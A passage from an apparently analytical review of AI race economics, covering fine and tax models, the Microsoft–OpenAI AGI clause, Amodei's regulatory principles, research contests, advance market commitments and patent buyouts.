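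The fee must also match the danger the deal adds, which Kapelko calculates as the increase in the chance of disaster times the damage. If the deal adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would do damage of 100, the right fee is 4, as above. If the damage would be 1,000, the right fee is 40, and the companies would do better to deal directly. The matchmaker would then collect nothing, and the race would still speed up. If direct deals cost too much to be worthwhile, as Kapelko assumes, a fee of 40 would prevent the deal, which is better than letting it go ahead. But the matchmaker would still raise no money for safety, so the mechanism is hardest to finance when the potential damage is greatest.

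The fund has to make the technology safe enough before the leading company reaches the point at which it would deploy, and research that also makes models more capable brings that point closer. Suppose a dollar's worth of leaked research speeds up the leader as much as a dollar of pure safety research speeds up the fund. If a fund with no leakage needs fees of 1 to win, the requirement grows as follows:

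| Share of the research that also raises capability | Fees needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 40% | 5 |
| 50% or more | No amount is enough |

Past the critical share, extra deals add at least as much to the leader's speed as to the fund's. Kapelko derives this result from a simplified model of safety that treats the latest rate of safety research as if it had applied all along. If safety instead accumulates over time, too many deals will make the fund lose whenever there is any leakage.

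Kapelko would therefore fund only projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability, and would publish every grant. But Kapelko acknowledges that researchers have no agreed way to apply this test to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because the same knowledge can help engineers find a flaw and build a stronger system. If a matchmaker cannot tell which projects pass the test, it would do better to arrange no deals.

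### The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

Microsoft supplied money and computing power to its partnership with OpenAI, and OpenAI did most of the research. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies that Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core development and becoming heavily dependent on OpenAI. GeekWire reported that Nadella wanted access to the resulting know-how so that Microsoft could keep building its own.

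The clause that the companies removed in April 2026 would have put that access at risk if OpenAI achieved AGI. Their 2019 contract defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached that point, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early. OpenAI had the private information and could thus gain by misreporting it.

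*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the attempts to fix this. A 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but the companies could still disagree about how much a system could earn. A system might also earn that much without outperforming people at most work.

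In October 2025 the companies brought in a third party. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The April 2026 terms, as Microsoft (2026) announced them, did not mention AGI at all:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Nobody needs to |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
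| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | OpenAI winds down transfers, except what Microsoft needs to sell products |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, whatever OpenAI's technology can do, up to a total cap |

The panel was a partial solution. OpenAI still had a reason to declare AGI early, since that would end its payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights, but it now needed outside agreement to do so. Only OpenAI could start the process, however, so the panel could do nothing about a declaration that came too late.

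The 2025 terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology for this before AGI was declared, its models had to stay below a limit on computing power. A private contract could in principle slow development this way, but the two companies set the limit far above what the leading models of the time had used, so it didn't restrict anyone at first.

Under the 2026 terms, nothing depends on the report, so there is no longer a reason to misreport. Someone familiar with Microsoft's position described the deal as trading exclusivity for certainty, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). That certainty is a drawback for anyone who wanted AGI kept out of ordinary commerce. In 2019 OpenAI offered to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies, but Microsoft's licence now covers OpenAI's models through 2032,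 however powerful they become.

The cap on payments also changes OpenAI's incentives. Press reports put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20 percent, and AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* puts the cap at $38 billion. At those figures, OpenAI keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar until the revenue covered by the deal reaches $190 billion, and the whole dollar after that. By Holmström's reasoning, this gives OpenAI a stronger motive to sell more, which is good for a business partnership but does not slow a race.

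Microsoft and OpenAI have kept their commercial ties but stopped sharing most of their research. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI between July and September 2026, almost 11 percent of Microsoft's sales. Microsoft still owned 24 percent of OpenAI. OpenAI had received much of Microsoft's money and computing power years earlier, and by 2026 it could buy computing power from other suppliers. OpenAI therefore had little more to gain by telling a competitor how it builds its models.

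## The view that a public authority must set the terms

Pledges and research partnerships all need the firms' consent, and one capable firm that refuses can keep the race going. Some people therefore want a public authority to set terms that bind every competitor. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, makes this case, arguing that even if most companies operate safely, one that defects can put the public at risk.

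A law can require every company to take part, but a company may still break it in secret. The penalty needs to be large enough to deter cheating but small enough for honest firms to tolerate, since inspectors sometimes punish the wrong firm.

### How large a fine can be

Suppose a safety scheme is worth *V* to each firm that belongs to it, because the other members take care too. Following the rules costs *C*. A cheat saves that cost and gains a further *G* by getting ahead, but spends *H* on hiding what it does. The authority fines a share *p*<sub>c</sub> of cheats and, by mistake, a share *p*<sub>h</sub> of honest firms. If the fine is *F*, the firms expect:

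- Honest member: *V* − *C* − *p*<sub>h</sub>*F*
- Cheat: *V* + *G* − *H* − *p*<sub>c</sub>*F*
- Firm outside the scheme: 0

Honesty pays better than cheating if

*F* > (*G* + *C* − *H*)/(*p*<sub>c</sub> − *p*<sub>h</sub>).

The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating, and the bottom is how much cheating raises a firm's chance of a fine. Honest membership pays better than staying out if

*F* < (*V* − *C*)/*p*<sub>h</sub>.

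For example, let membership be worth €0.48 billion and the rules cost €0.20 billion to follow. Cheating brings in an extra €0.35 billion and costs €0.10 billion to hide. The authority fines half of all cheats and 6 percent of honest firms. The gain from cheating is then 0.45 and the difference between the two chances is 0.44, so the fine must be more than €1.02 billion. An honest firm gains 0.28 from membership before any fines, so the fine must be less than €4.67 billion. The range changes as follows if one number changes at a time:

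| Change | Smallest fine that deters cheats | Largest fine that honest firms accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| Authority fines 75% of cheats | 0.65 | 4.67 |
| Authority fines 15% of cheats | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| Authority fines 20% of honest firms | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Scheme covers 30% of frontier capacity instead of 60% | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Scheme covers all frontier capacity | 1.02 | 10.00 |

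In the third, fourth and fifth rows, no fine works, because any fine that deters cheats also drives honest firms away.

Better detection is more useful than a larger fine. At a fine of 1.46, an honest member does 0.19 better than either a cheat or an outsider. Raising the fine by 50% widens the gap with the cheat to 0.51 but narrows the gap with the outsider to 0.15. If the authority instead catches 50% more cheats, the gap with the cheat widens to 0.56 and honest members lose nothing.

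The last two rows show the advantage of a law over a voluntary scheme. Membership is worth more when more rivals take care, so there may be no workable fine for a scheme that starts with a few companies, whereas a wide range of fines can work under a law that covers everyone. The fine still has an upper limit, because a company can give up frontier work or move abroad.

### When regulation slows harmless work

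A rule that deters risk-taking can do harm if the risks were worth taking. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) examine this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They use evolutionary game theory, in which firms copy the strategies that have earned the most.

In their model, two firms compete for a prize. A careful firm moves at speed 1 and a careless one at a higher speed *s*. If a careless firm wins, it has a probability *p* of losing everything in a disaster. Payoffs are measured per period, so finishing sooner is worth more. Ignoring the small profits and costs along the way, two careful firms earn 1/2 each and two careless firms earn *s*(1 − *p*)/2 each. If only one is careless, it earns *s*(1 − *p*) and its rival earns nothing.

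Both firms are better off rushing if *p* is less than 1 − 1/*s*. But a firm whose rival is equally likely to be careful or careless does better to rush whenever *p* is less than 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is a higher limit. Copying leads firms to the strategy that wins this second comparison. If careless firms move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the results are:

| Chance of disaster | What firms end up doing | What would be best for both |
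|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Rush | Rush |
| 33% to 78% | Rush | Take care |
| Above 78% | Take care | Take care |

Regulation is needed only in the middle row. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, a rule that forces both firms to be careful costs them a sixth of what they would otherwise earn. A regulator could exempt such projects if it knew the risk, but nobody knows the risk early in a technology's development. As the number of firms rises above two, the range of risk in which they are careful without regulation shrinks and eventually disappears.

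Han and colleagues therefore propose to punish only firms that break a promise. Before the race, each firm may offer to be careful, and the agreement takes effect if both do. If one firm refuses, it may take risks openly, but the firm that wanted an agreement then rushes too. With the same speeds and a 50 percent chance of disaster, two signatories earn 0.5 each, while a firm that refuses earns 0.375. At a 20 percent chance, a firm that refuses earns 0.6. So firms have a reason to sign when care is best for both and to refuse when it isn't, and the regulator doesn't need to know which case applies.

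The agreement still needs enforcement, because a firm that signs and then rushes against a careful partner earns 0.75 in the first case. The penalty in the model slows the cheating firm. If the partner imposes the penalty, the partner also slows down, but an outside institution can impose it without slowing the honest firm. Han and colleagues found that commitments with penalties gave good results for society throughout the short races they studied, and produced more safety in the middle range than punishment alone.

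These results depend on the assumption that a disaster hurts only the firm that caused it. If a disaster also does damage to other people equal to the value of the prize, rushing is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below 17 percent. If the damage is ten times the prize, the limit is 3 percent. So the worry about over-regulation is strongest for ordinary AI products. For a technology that could cause a catastrophe, it is hard to justify letting a reckless firm opt out by refusing to sign.

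### What a common speed limit achieves

Gan's model of three racing AI companies shows how much depends on binding them all. The table compares a limit on capability research that one company adopts alone with the same limit on all three:

| Limit on capability research, as a share of computing power | Chance of catastrophe if one company adopts it | Chance of catastrophe if it binds all three |
|---|---|---|
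| 50% (the racing level) | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

When one company cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The one company's cut achieves 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every company.

Gan explains the difference by what a company gains and loses from a month's delay. The model measures danger as hazard, which adds up over time and, for small risks, is about the same as a probability. At the racing pace, a month's delay by all three companies would remove 8.3 points of hazard, because safety researchers would have more time to prepare for each new level of capability. If only one company delays, it removes a third of that, or 2.8 points. That company loses about the same amount, 0.25 from receiving its winnings later and 2.5 from worse odds of winning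 the commercial prize, so it has no reason to slow down.

A rule that delays every company removes the full 8.3 points, and each company loses only 0.25 points because nobody's odds change. The companies then do best as a group if they keep slowing until another month would save only 0.25 points. They take 69 months to get through a period that takes 18 months in a race.

The contest for the prize and the hazard externality both keep the companies above that pace. If a head start no longer improved a company's odds of winning, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If companies instead counted all the hazard they add but still competed for the prize, it would fall to 33 percent. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule by the first comparison and 39 percent by the second, an average of 65 percent.

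Immediate publication of all capability findings works as well as the common rule because it removes both forces. A company that speeds up increases the risk without gaining an advantage over its rivals. A law could require publication, but allowing a delay of even a few months would bring back some of the competition.

The White House accord does less well in the model because its audits leave each company free to choose its speed. Suppose the audits led every company to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The companies would then put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common speed limit, it would be 4 percent. Writing the accord into law would make the audits compulsory, but Gan points out that the companies would still choose their own speed.

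These numbers are only as reliable as their inputs, most of which Gan assumes. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies in the model would devote half their computing power to capability research, so the model cannot show that the contest is really that strong. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average, and the hazard externality becomes the larger force. If that chance is below about 12 percent, or the race would take less than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed half.

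The case for delay also depends on safety knowledge growing over time. If it didn't, the companies would not slow down at all, either on their own or under a common rule. With a race of 36 months instead of 18, the common rule still does much better and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4 percent. But 69 months is not a recommended pace, because Gan counts only the companies' own stakes. The model leaves out the people who would benefit from earlier AI and those outside the companies who would suffer in a catastrophe.

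### Taxes, liability, limits and licences

An authority can make companies pay for risk or forbid it. Suppose a company's plan adds 1 percentage point to the chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage to other people. A tax on risk would charge the company $1 billion in advance. Liability would charge it $100 billion if the accident happened, which is the same on average if the company has $100 billion. If it has only $20 billion, it expects to pay $0.2 billion and ignores four fifths of the damage. Myerson's manager illustrates the same difficulty, since he has to put up personal assets before investors can trust him.

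Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for its risk before an accident, through a premium. Because the insurer expects to pay for accidents, it has a reason to inspect the company. But insurers can also go bankrupt, and nobody can collect after a catastrophe that destroys the courts and the insurers along with everyone else. A tax still works in that case, but the authority must estimate the risk in advance, whereas a court can wait to see the damage.

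A tax would also have to be very high to end a race. By Gan's figures, a tax equal to the damage each company's risk does to its two rivals would lower the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent. To slow the companies to the pace of the common rule, the tax would have to be 16 times as high, because it would also have to cancel what a company gains by getting ahead. The public would lose far more in a catastrophe than the companies would, so a tax on the full damage could well reach that level, though few governments would find it easy to pass.

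The standard of liability also matters. Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, in a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under that standard, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the remaining danger, so it has no reason to slow down unless courts treat speed itself as careless. A company liable for all the harm it caused would have reason to consider that danger too. US Congressman Ro Khanna has called for criminal penalties alongside civil liability, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Executives may fear prison even when their company has too little money to pay for the damage.

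To limit computing power, an authority only has to measure how companies use their chips, not estimate risk or damage. But mild limits achieve little. In Gan's model, cutting capability research from 50 to 25 percent of computing power lengthens the race from 18 months to only 22, partly because the companies keep adding chips. A much stricter law could require companies to give at least 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 percent to safety, leaving 5 percent for capability research. Companies would then have a reason to label capability work as safety research, and inspectors might be unable to tell the difference.

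A public authority can license independent experts to assess companies. The Frontier Act, a bill from July 2026, would create an official in the US Department of Commerce to issue these licences. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend a company's development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties.

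Only the largest companies would have to hire licensed assessors for continuous checks. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* sets the thresholds at revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. A company must meet both, so a start-up that spent $20 billion of its investors' money but had little revenue would escape the strictest checks. amuseonx worries more that a shortage of assessors could keep new companies waiting until their money ran out. Lenient assessors will also attract more business if companies choose and pay them, so the bill has rules on conflicts of interest.

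A cap on risk uses similar assessors but limits the danger directly. In the version Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, third parties estimate each company's risk and the government forbids anything above the cap. In Gan's worked example, such a cap lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Unlike a tax, a cap doesn't let a rich company buy the right to be reckless. But it gives companies no reason to reduce their risk below the limit, and the risks of several companies add up. If three companies each run an independent 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14 percent.

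### Amodei's proposals for law

Amodei called in September for companies and governments to agree on pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, sets out five principles for legislation. The fifth would let the government block a model whose capabilities had outgrown its safeguards, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains. The principles affect the companies' incentives in different ways:

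| Principle | What the law would require | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and reports of serious incidents | A company that hides a known danger breaks the law |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or licensed organisation, and government power to block training, internal use or release | A company can lose the reward for a model that fails |
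| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders in every frontier company with access much like that of employees | Cheats are more likely to get caught |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait, perhaps of 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model helps to build later ones | A better model gives its owner less of a head start on the next |
| Pacing | Power to block training or use when capabilities pass set thresholds without matching safeguards | Safety work becomes a way to go faster |

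The waiting period shows why Amodei wants a law. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In Gan's model, arriving three months after two equally matched rivals lowers a company's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 29 percent. A 14-day delay lowers it by less than 1 percentage point. If all three companies wait 90 days, their chances don't change. A company can therefore support a long wait for everyone but choose a short one when acting alone.

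A wait would slow the race only to the extent that the newest models speed up research. Companies could continue their research with older models in the meantime, and could try to avoid the wait by improving their models in steps too small for any new model to count as significantly more capable.

The fifth principle comes closest to Gan's common rule, because it would govern speed directly. It also resembles the safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where capability may advance as fast as safety research does. A company that wants to move faster would have to improve its safeguards first. But the law would reward safeguards that pass the tests, and passing a test may cost a company less than making a model safe.

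thezvi makes a similar criticism of the first two principles. Companies already test their models, and one that wanted to could fill a risk report with harmless material. Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its own policy. The reports would be worth more if the authority could reject them and stop the model, which Amodei's second principle allows.

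Amodei would keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with these rules. This makes up for some of the weaknesses of testing, because a company that knows of a danger the official tests miss still has a reason to fix it, as long as it could afford to pay for the harm.

Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further and propose a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) contrasts with Amodei's plan. An effective ban would remove the reward for building superintelligence first, though companies would still compete to get as close to the banned level as possible. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because the technology could do great good. US legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026. Steven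 Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the new Democratic majority in Congress to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto the attempt.

### What the authority does not know

Regulators know less about AI models than the companies that build them, which is an objection to letting regulators set the terms. Amodei takes this objection seriously in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed laws might have imposed useless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. By 2026 Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for binding tests, which he would model on the rules for aircraft.

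Experts and inspectors can help the authority learn some of what companies know, but it also needs companies to volunteer information. Suppose a company discovers a dangerous flaw, and reporting it would lead to a pause that costs $2 billion. If the company keeps quiet, an inspector has a one in four chance of finding the flaw, in which case the company must both pause and pay a fine. The company gains by reporting only if the fine is more than $6 billion. If the pause costs half as much for companies that report, a fine of just over $2 billion is enough. The same fine is also enough with the full pause if inspectors find half of all hidden flaws.

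Under this kind of leniency, the pause may be too short for the company to repair the flaw, and a company that expects mild treatment has less reason to prevent flaws. Embedded evaluators don't have these drawbacks because they raise the chance of discovery instead of relying on leniency. They would do the most good if the law let them report to the authority without the company's permission.

The authority can also choose rules that require less knowledge. It can measure a waiting period or a share of computing power more easily than a model's chance of causing a catastrophe. But these rules slow safe and dangerous projects alike, which is the harm Han and colleagues warn about.

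### Rivals abroad

A national law doesn't bind foreign developers, and InfoCom notes that President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for milder rules. Amodei proposes slowing China as well. He wants Congress to pass three bills on chips and chip-making equipment: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). He would also cut off China's remote access to data centres and protect American models from theft and copying.

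The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument, because a longer lead lets the leader take more care. But export controls may also increase enmity, and if they doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be no safer than before. The companies must also use the extra lead for safety, which is why Amodei combines the controls with domestic rules.

The size of the lead limits what those rules can achieve. Gan works out the best common rule that delays the companies by no more than 12 months. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. The unrestricted rule lowers it to 6 percent but delays the companies by more than four years. Neither figure includes any danger from foreign developers. thezvi thinks the United States has a larger lead than Amodei suggests, which would leave room for a stricter rule.

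A longer slowdown would need an agreement between governments. The United States and China could limit the size of training runs and verify the limit by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles is a precedent. Under it, the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's sites. Inspectors can count chips much as they counted missiles, but they would find it harder to check research into better algorithms, which let a developer build a stronger model with the same chips.

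## The view that buyers and funders should pay for the result they want

On this view, firms should keep competing, but a sponsor should change what they compete for by paying for safe or useful results. The sponsor can be a government, a charity or a large customer. A government can offer money even to foreign developers it cannot compel.

A reward can give firms the same incentive as a penalty. Suppose a sponsor pays a bonus of 2 to each firm in the testing game whose product passes an inspection. A careful firm always passes, and a firm that rushes fails with probability *p*. Rushing costs a firm 2*p* in lost bonuses on average, the same as with the deposit of 2, so being careful is better if *p* is more than one half. Unlike with a deposit, a firm cannot lose by entering, so a bonus can reach firms that have no assets to forfeit or that no authority can compel. The drawback is that the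 sponsor must pay 4 whenever both firms are careful, whereas deposits are returned to careful firms.

### Contests for the best result

A sponsor cannot pay firms to try hard, because it cannot see their effort. It may not be able to pay for good results either, if a court could not tell whether a result was good. In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) showed that a research tournament can solve both problems. The sponsor announces a prize and gives it to the best entry. It owes the same prize whoever wins, so it gains nothing by finding fault with the entries.

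Suppose two equal firms compete for a prize worth *V*. The firm that spends more wins, and neither gets its spending back. If a firm could predict its rival's spending, it would spend slightly more, or nothing if winning cost more than *V*. So each firm has to be unpredictable. If the rival is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and *V*, a firm that spends *b* wins with probability *b*/*V* and expects a profit of

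(*b*/*V*)*V* − *b* = 0.

This is zero for every *b* up to *V*, so the firm can do no better than choose at random in the same way. In equilibrium each firm therefore spends *V*/2 on average, and their combined spending averages *V*, the full value of the prize.

Extra firms do not raise the total. If the prize is worth 100 and all the firms behave alike, the averages are:

| Firms | Each spends | All spend together | The winner spends |
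|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 67 |
| 3 | 33 | 100 | 60 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 53 |

A sponsor that will use only the best entry should invite two firms. Fullerton and McAfee (1999) found that two is the best number in a large class of contests, even when the firms differ in ability. The sponsor then has to pick the right two, so Fullerton and McAfee designed an auction in which firms bid for places in the contest and the most qualified firms win.

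Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, also recommend two firms, but would let each name the prize it wants for its innovation. If one firm is more efficient, the sponsor often does best to handicap it. For example, if the prize is worth 100 to one firm and 50 to the other, the weaker firm often gives up, which lets the stronger one spend less, and together they spend 37.5. If the sponsor halves the stronger firm's prize, the contest is even and they spend 50.

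Research also involves luck. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) studies firms that pay for each attempt and stop when they have a result they are willing to submit. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per attempt, two firms each hold out for a result in the top 2 percent of what is possible, which takes 50 attempts on average. Five firms each settle for the top 5 percent, which takes about 20 attempts. The total cost is the same, but the best result from two firms is slightly better.

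The advice changes if each firm has time for only a few attempts. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that if attempts are cheap, an extra rival can make every firm more demanding. This corrects Taylor, who concluded that each firm's effort always falls as rivals join. Larger fields can also be better when rare results are worth far more than typical ones. Korpeoglu (2015) likewise argues that open entry is best more often than earlier theory suggested, because a stronger runner-up forces everyone to work harder.

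Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests and found that most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. A sponsor that wants a steady improvement in a known safety method should probably invite a few strong teams. It has more reason to open the contest to everyone if it is looking for a breakthrough that nobody can foresee and time is short.

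### A safety score as the bid

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes regulating AI through such a contest. A regulator sets a minimum safety score and forbids the release of any model below it. Each company decides how much to spend on raising its model's score. The regulator then randomly pairs the models that pass, and the company with the higher score in each pair wins a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get back what they spent.

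With a minimum score alone, companies spend just enough to pass. Bornstein and colleagues prove that the bonus leads every participating company to spend more than that. For instance, suppose passing costs 20 and releasing a model is worth more than 20 to every company. The bonus is worth between 0 and 10 to each company, with all values equally likely, and only the company knows its own value. By their formula, a company that values the bonus at *v* spends an extra *v*²/20, which is 1.25 if *v* is 5 and 5 if *v* is 10.

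The average extra spending is 1.67 per company, half the average value of the bonuses the regulator awards. Two equal companies that knew each other's valuations would spend the full value of the bonus, as in the contest above. Here the companies keep the other half because their valuations are private.

Bornstein and colleagues also calculated the auction's effects under two assumed distributions of how much companies value release and the bonus. The auction raised participation by up to 15 percent and spending on compliance by up to 20 percent, compared with a minimum score alone. No real company took part, so these figures show only what rational companies would do under the assumptions.

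A private funder could pay the bonus but could not enforce the minimum score, since only a government can forbid a release. Random pairing is also somewhat unfair, because the company with the second-safest model gets nothing if it is paired with the company that has the safest. Bornstein and colleagues suggest that the regulator could instead pay according to rank, so that a company in the middle would receive half the bonus.

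### The pneumococcal vaccine

A contest rewards the best entry, but a buyer may want several suppliers and a large quantity. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, at a set price, if it meets a set standard. The promise solves a hold-up problem, which Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) modelled in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. If a firm builds a factory for 100 to make vaccine worth 150 to a buyer, the buyer may then bargain the payment down to 75. A firm that expects this won't build the factory unless the buyer has committed in advance.

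The first such commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, runs the scheme and describes it in *How it works*:

1. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. The World Bank holds the donors' payments on its own balance sheet, which makes the promise easier to trust.
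2. The scheme sets a minimum standard for the vaccine, and an independent committee decides whether a product meets it.
3. A manufacturer commits to supply part of a target of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose.
4. In return, it receives the same proportion of the fund. A firm that promises 50 million doses a year gets a quarter, or $375 million, paid as an extra $3.50 on about a fifth of its doses. It therefore earns up to $7 a dose at first and at most $3.50 later.
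5. The countries that receive the vaccine pay a small part of the price.

The link between the fund and each firm's promised supply matters because a lone manufacturer that received a simple subsidy on every dose could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, just more slowly (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, *Advance Market Commitments*, 2020).

The scheme started in 2009. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, and by 2016 manufacturers were supplying more than 160 million. By 2018 nearly half the children in the eligible countries were getting the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Prices also fell. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020) reports that in June 2020 a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, agreed to charge $2 a dose, 43 percent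 less than the starting price.

Kremer and his co-authors, who had helped to design the scheme, estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. They don't credit all of these to the commitment, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. MSF Access Campaign (2020) lists speeding up research on suitable vaccines as the scheme's first aim. But such vaccines were already in late trials when the donors made their pledge, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether a commitment can bring about an invention.

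The evidence on production and uptake is better. At about the same time, Gavi supported purchases of a pneumococcal vaccine with an advance commitment and a rotavirus vaccine without one. In the countries Gavi serves, coverage caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised against pneumococcal disease. This is one comparison between two different vaccines, so the commitment may not explain the whole gap, but its design should make supply expand faster.

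The donors may have paid more than they had to, since both original manufacturers stayed when the price fell to $2.90. But setting the price too low would have been a worse mistake. Kremer and colleagues compare $3.50 with a price of $2, which the firms might refuse. If the donors' next-best use of the money costs $1,638 per year of healthy life, the lower price is better only when the chance of refusal is below 1.5 percent. If the next-best use costs $150, the chance need only be below 25 percent.

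If a product is far from existing, a buyer would have to change the design of the scheme. Reserving money for later suppliers brings competition, but it weakens the incentive to invent the product first. The countries' own payments also matter more, because they keep donors from buying something that meets the standard on paper but that nobody wants.

### Patent buyouts and prizes

A sponsor can also wait until an invention exists and then buy the rights to it. In 1839 the French government bought the patent on the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, by granting pensions to the inventor and his partner. It then let almost everyone use the process for free. Within months, translators had put the instructions into a dozen languages, and other inventors soon improved the chemistry and lenses.

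*Patent Buyouts* (Kremer, 1998) proposed using an auction to set the price a government pays for a patent. Other firms bid for the patent, and the government uses the bids to estimate what it would earn, then offers the inventor a multiple of that sum. The government gives most of the patents it buys to the public but sells a few, chosen at random, to the highest bidder, so bidders have a reason to bid what they think a patent is worth.

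The government pays a multiple of the bid because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners, at least twice as much by Kremer's estimate. The multiple also makes inventors more willing to sell when only they know what their patents are worth. Suppose a patent is equally likely to be worth any amount from $40 million to $100 million, and only the inventor knows which. If the government offered only the market value, bidders would expect the inventor to sell only a low-value patent. They would bid $40 million, and the inventor would refuse. If the government doubles the bid, bidders can safely offer the average, $70 million. The inventor then receives $140 million and always sells.

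Buyouts suit safety methods because a method does more good when every company can use it than when one company owns it. But an inventor could bribe bidders to inflate the price, which Kremer considers perhaps the chief weakness. The sponsor may also break its promise to pay. South Carolina bought the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin for $50,000 in 1802, then stopped paying, sued to get its money back and had Whitney arrested. Its legislature reversed course in 1804.

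A prize announced in advance has similar problems if its rules are vague. The British government offered £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea, and the inventor of the marine chronometer struggled to collect it. The Ansari X Prize had clearer terms. It offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed craft to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The 26 teams together spent more than $100 million, and SpaceShipOne won in 2004. In the simple contest model, total spending does not exceed the prize, so the teams must have expected other rewards, such as fame and later business. A sponsor can therefore get a great deal of research for its money if success also has commercial value, although much of the effort goes into losing entries.

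### How much safety ordinary customers buy

A sponsor needs to pay only for safety that the market does not already provide. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how much that is. In the paper's setup, one AI company provides a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency suffers, not the provider. But the provider can charge more for a safer model, so it has some reason to make one.

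The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

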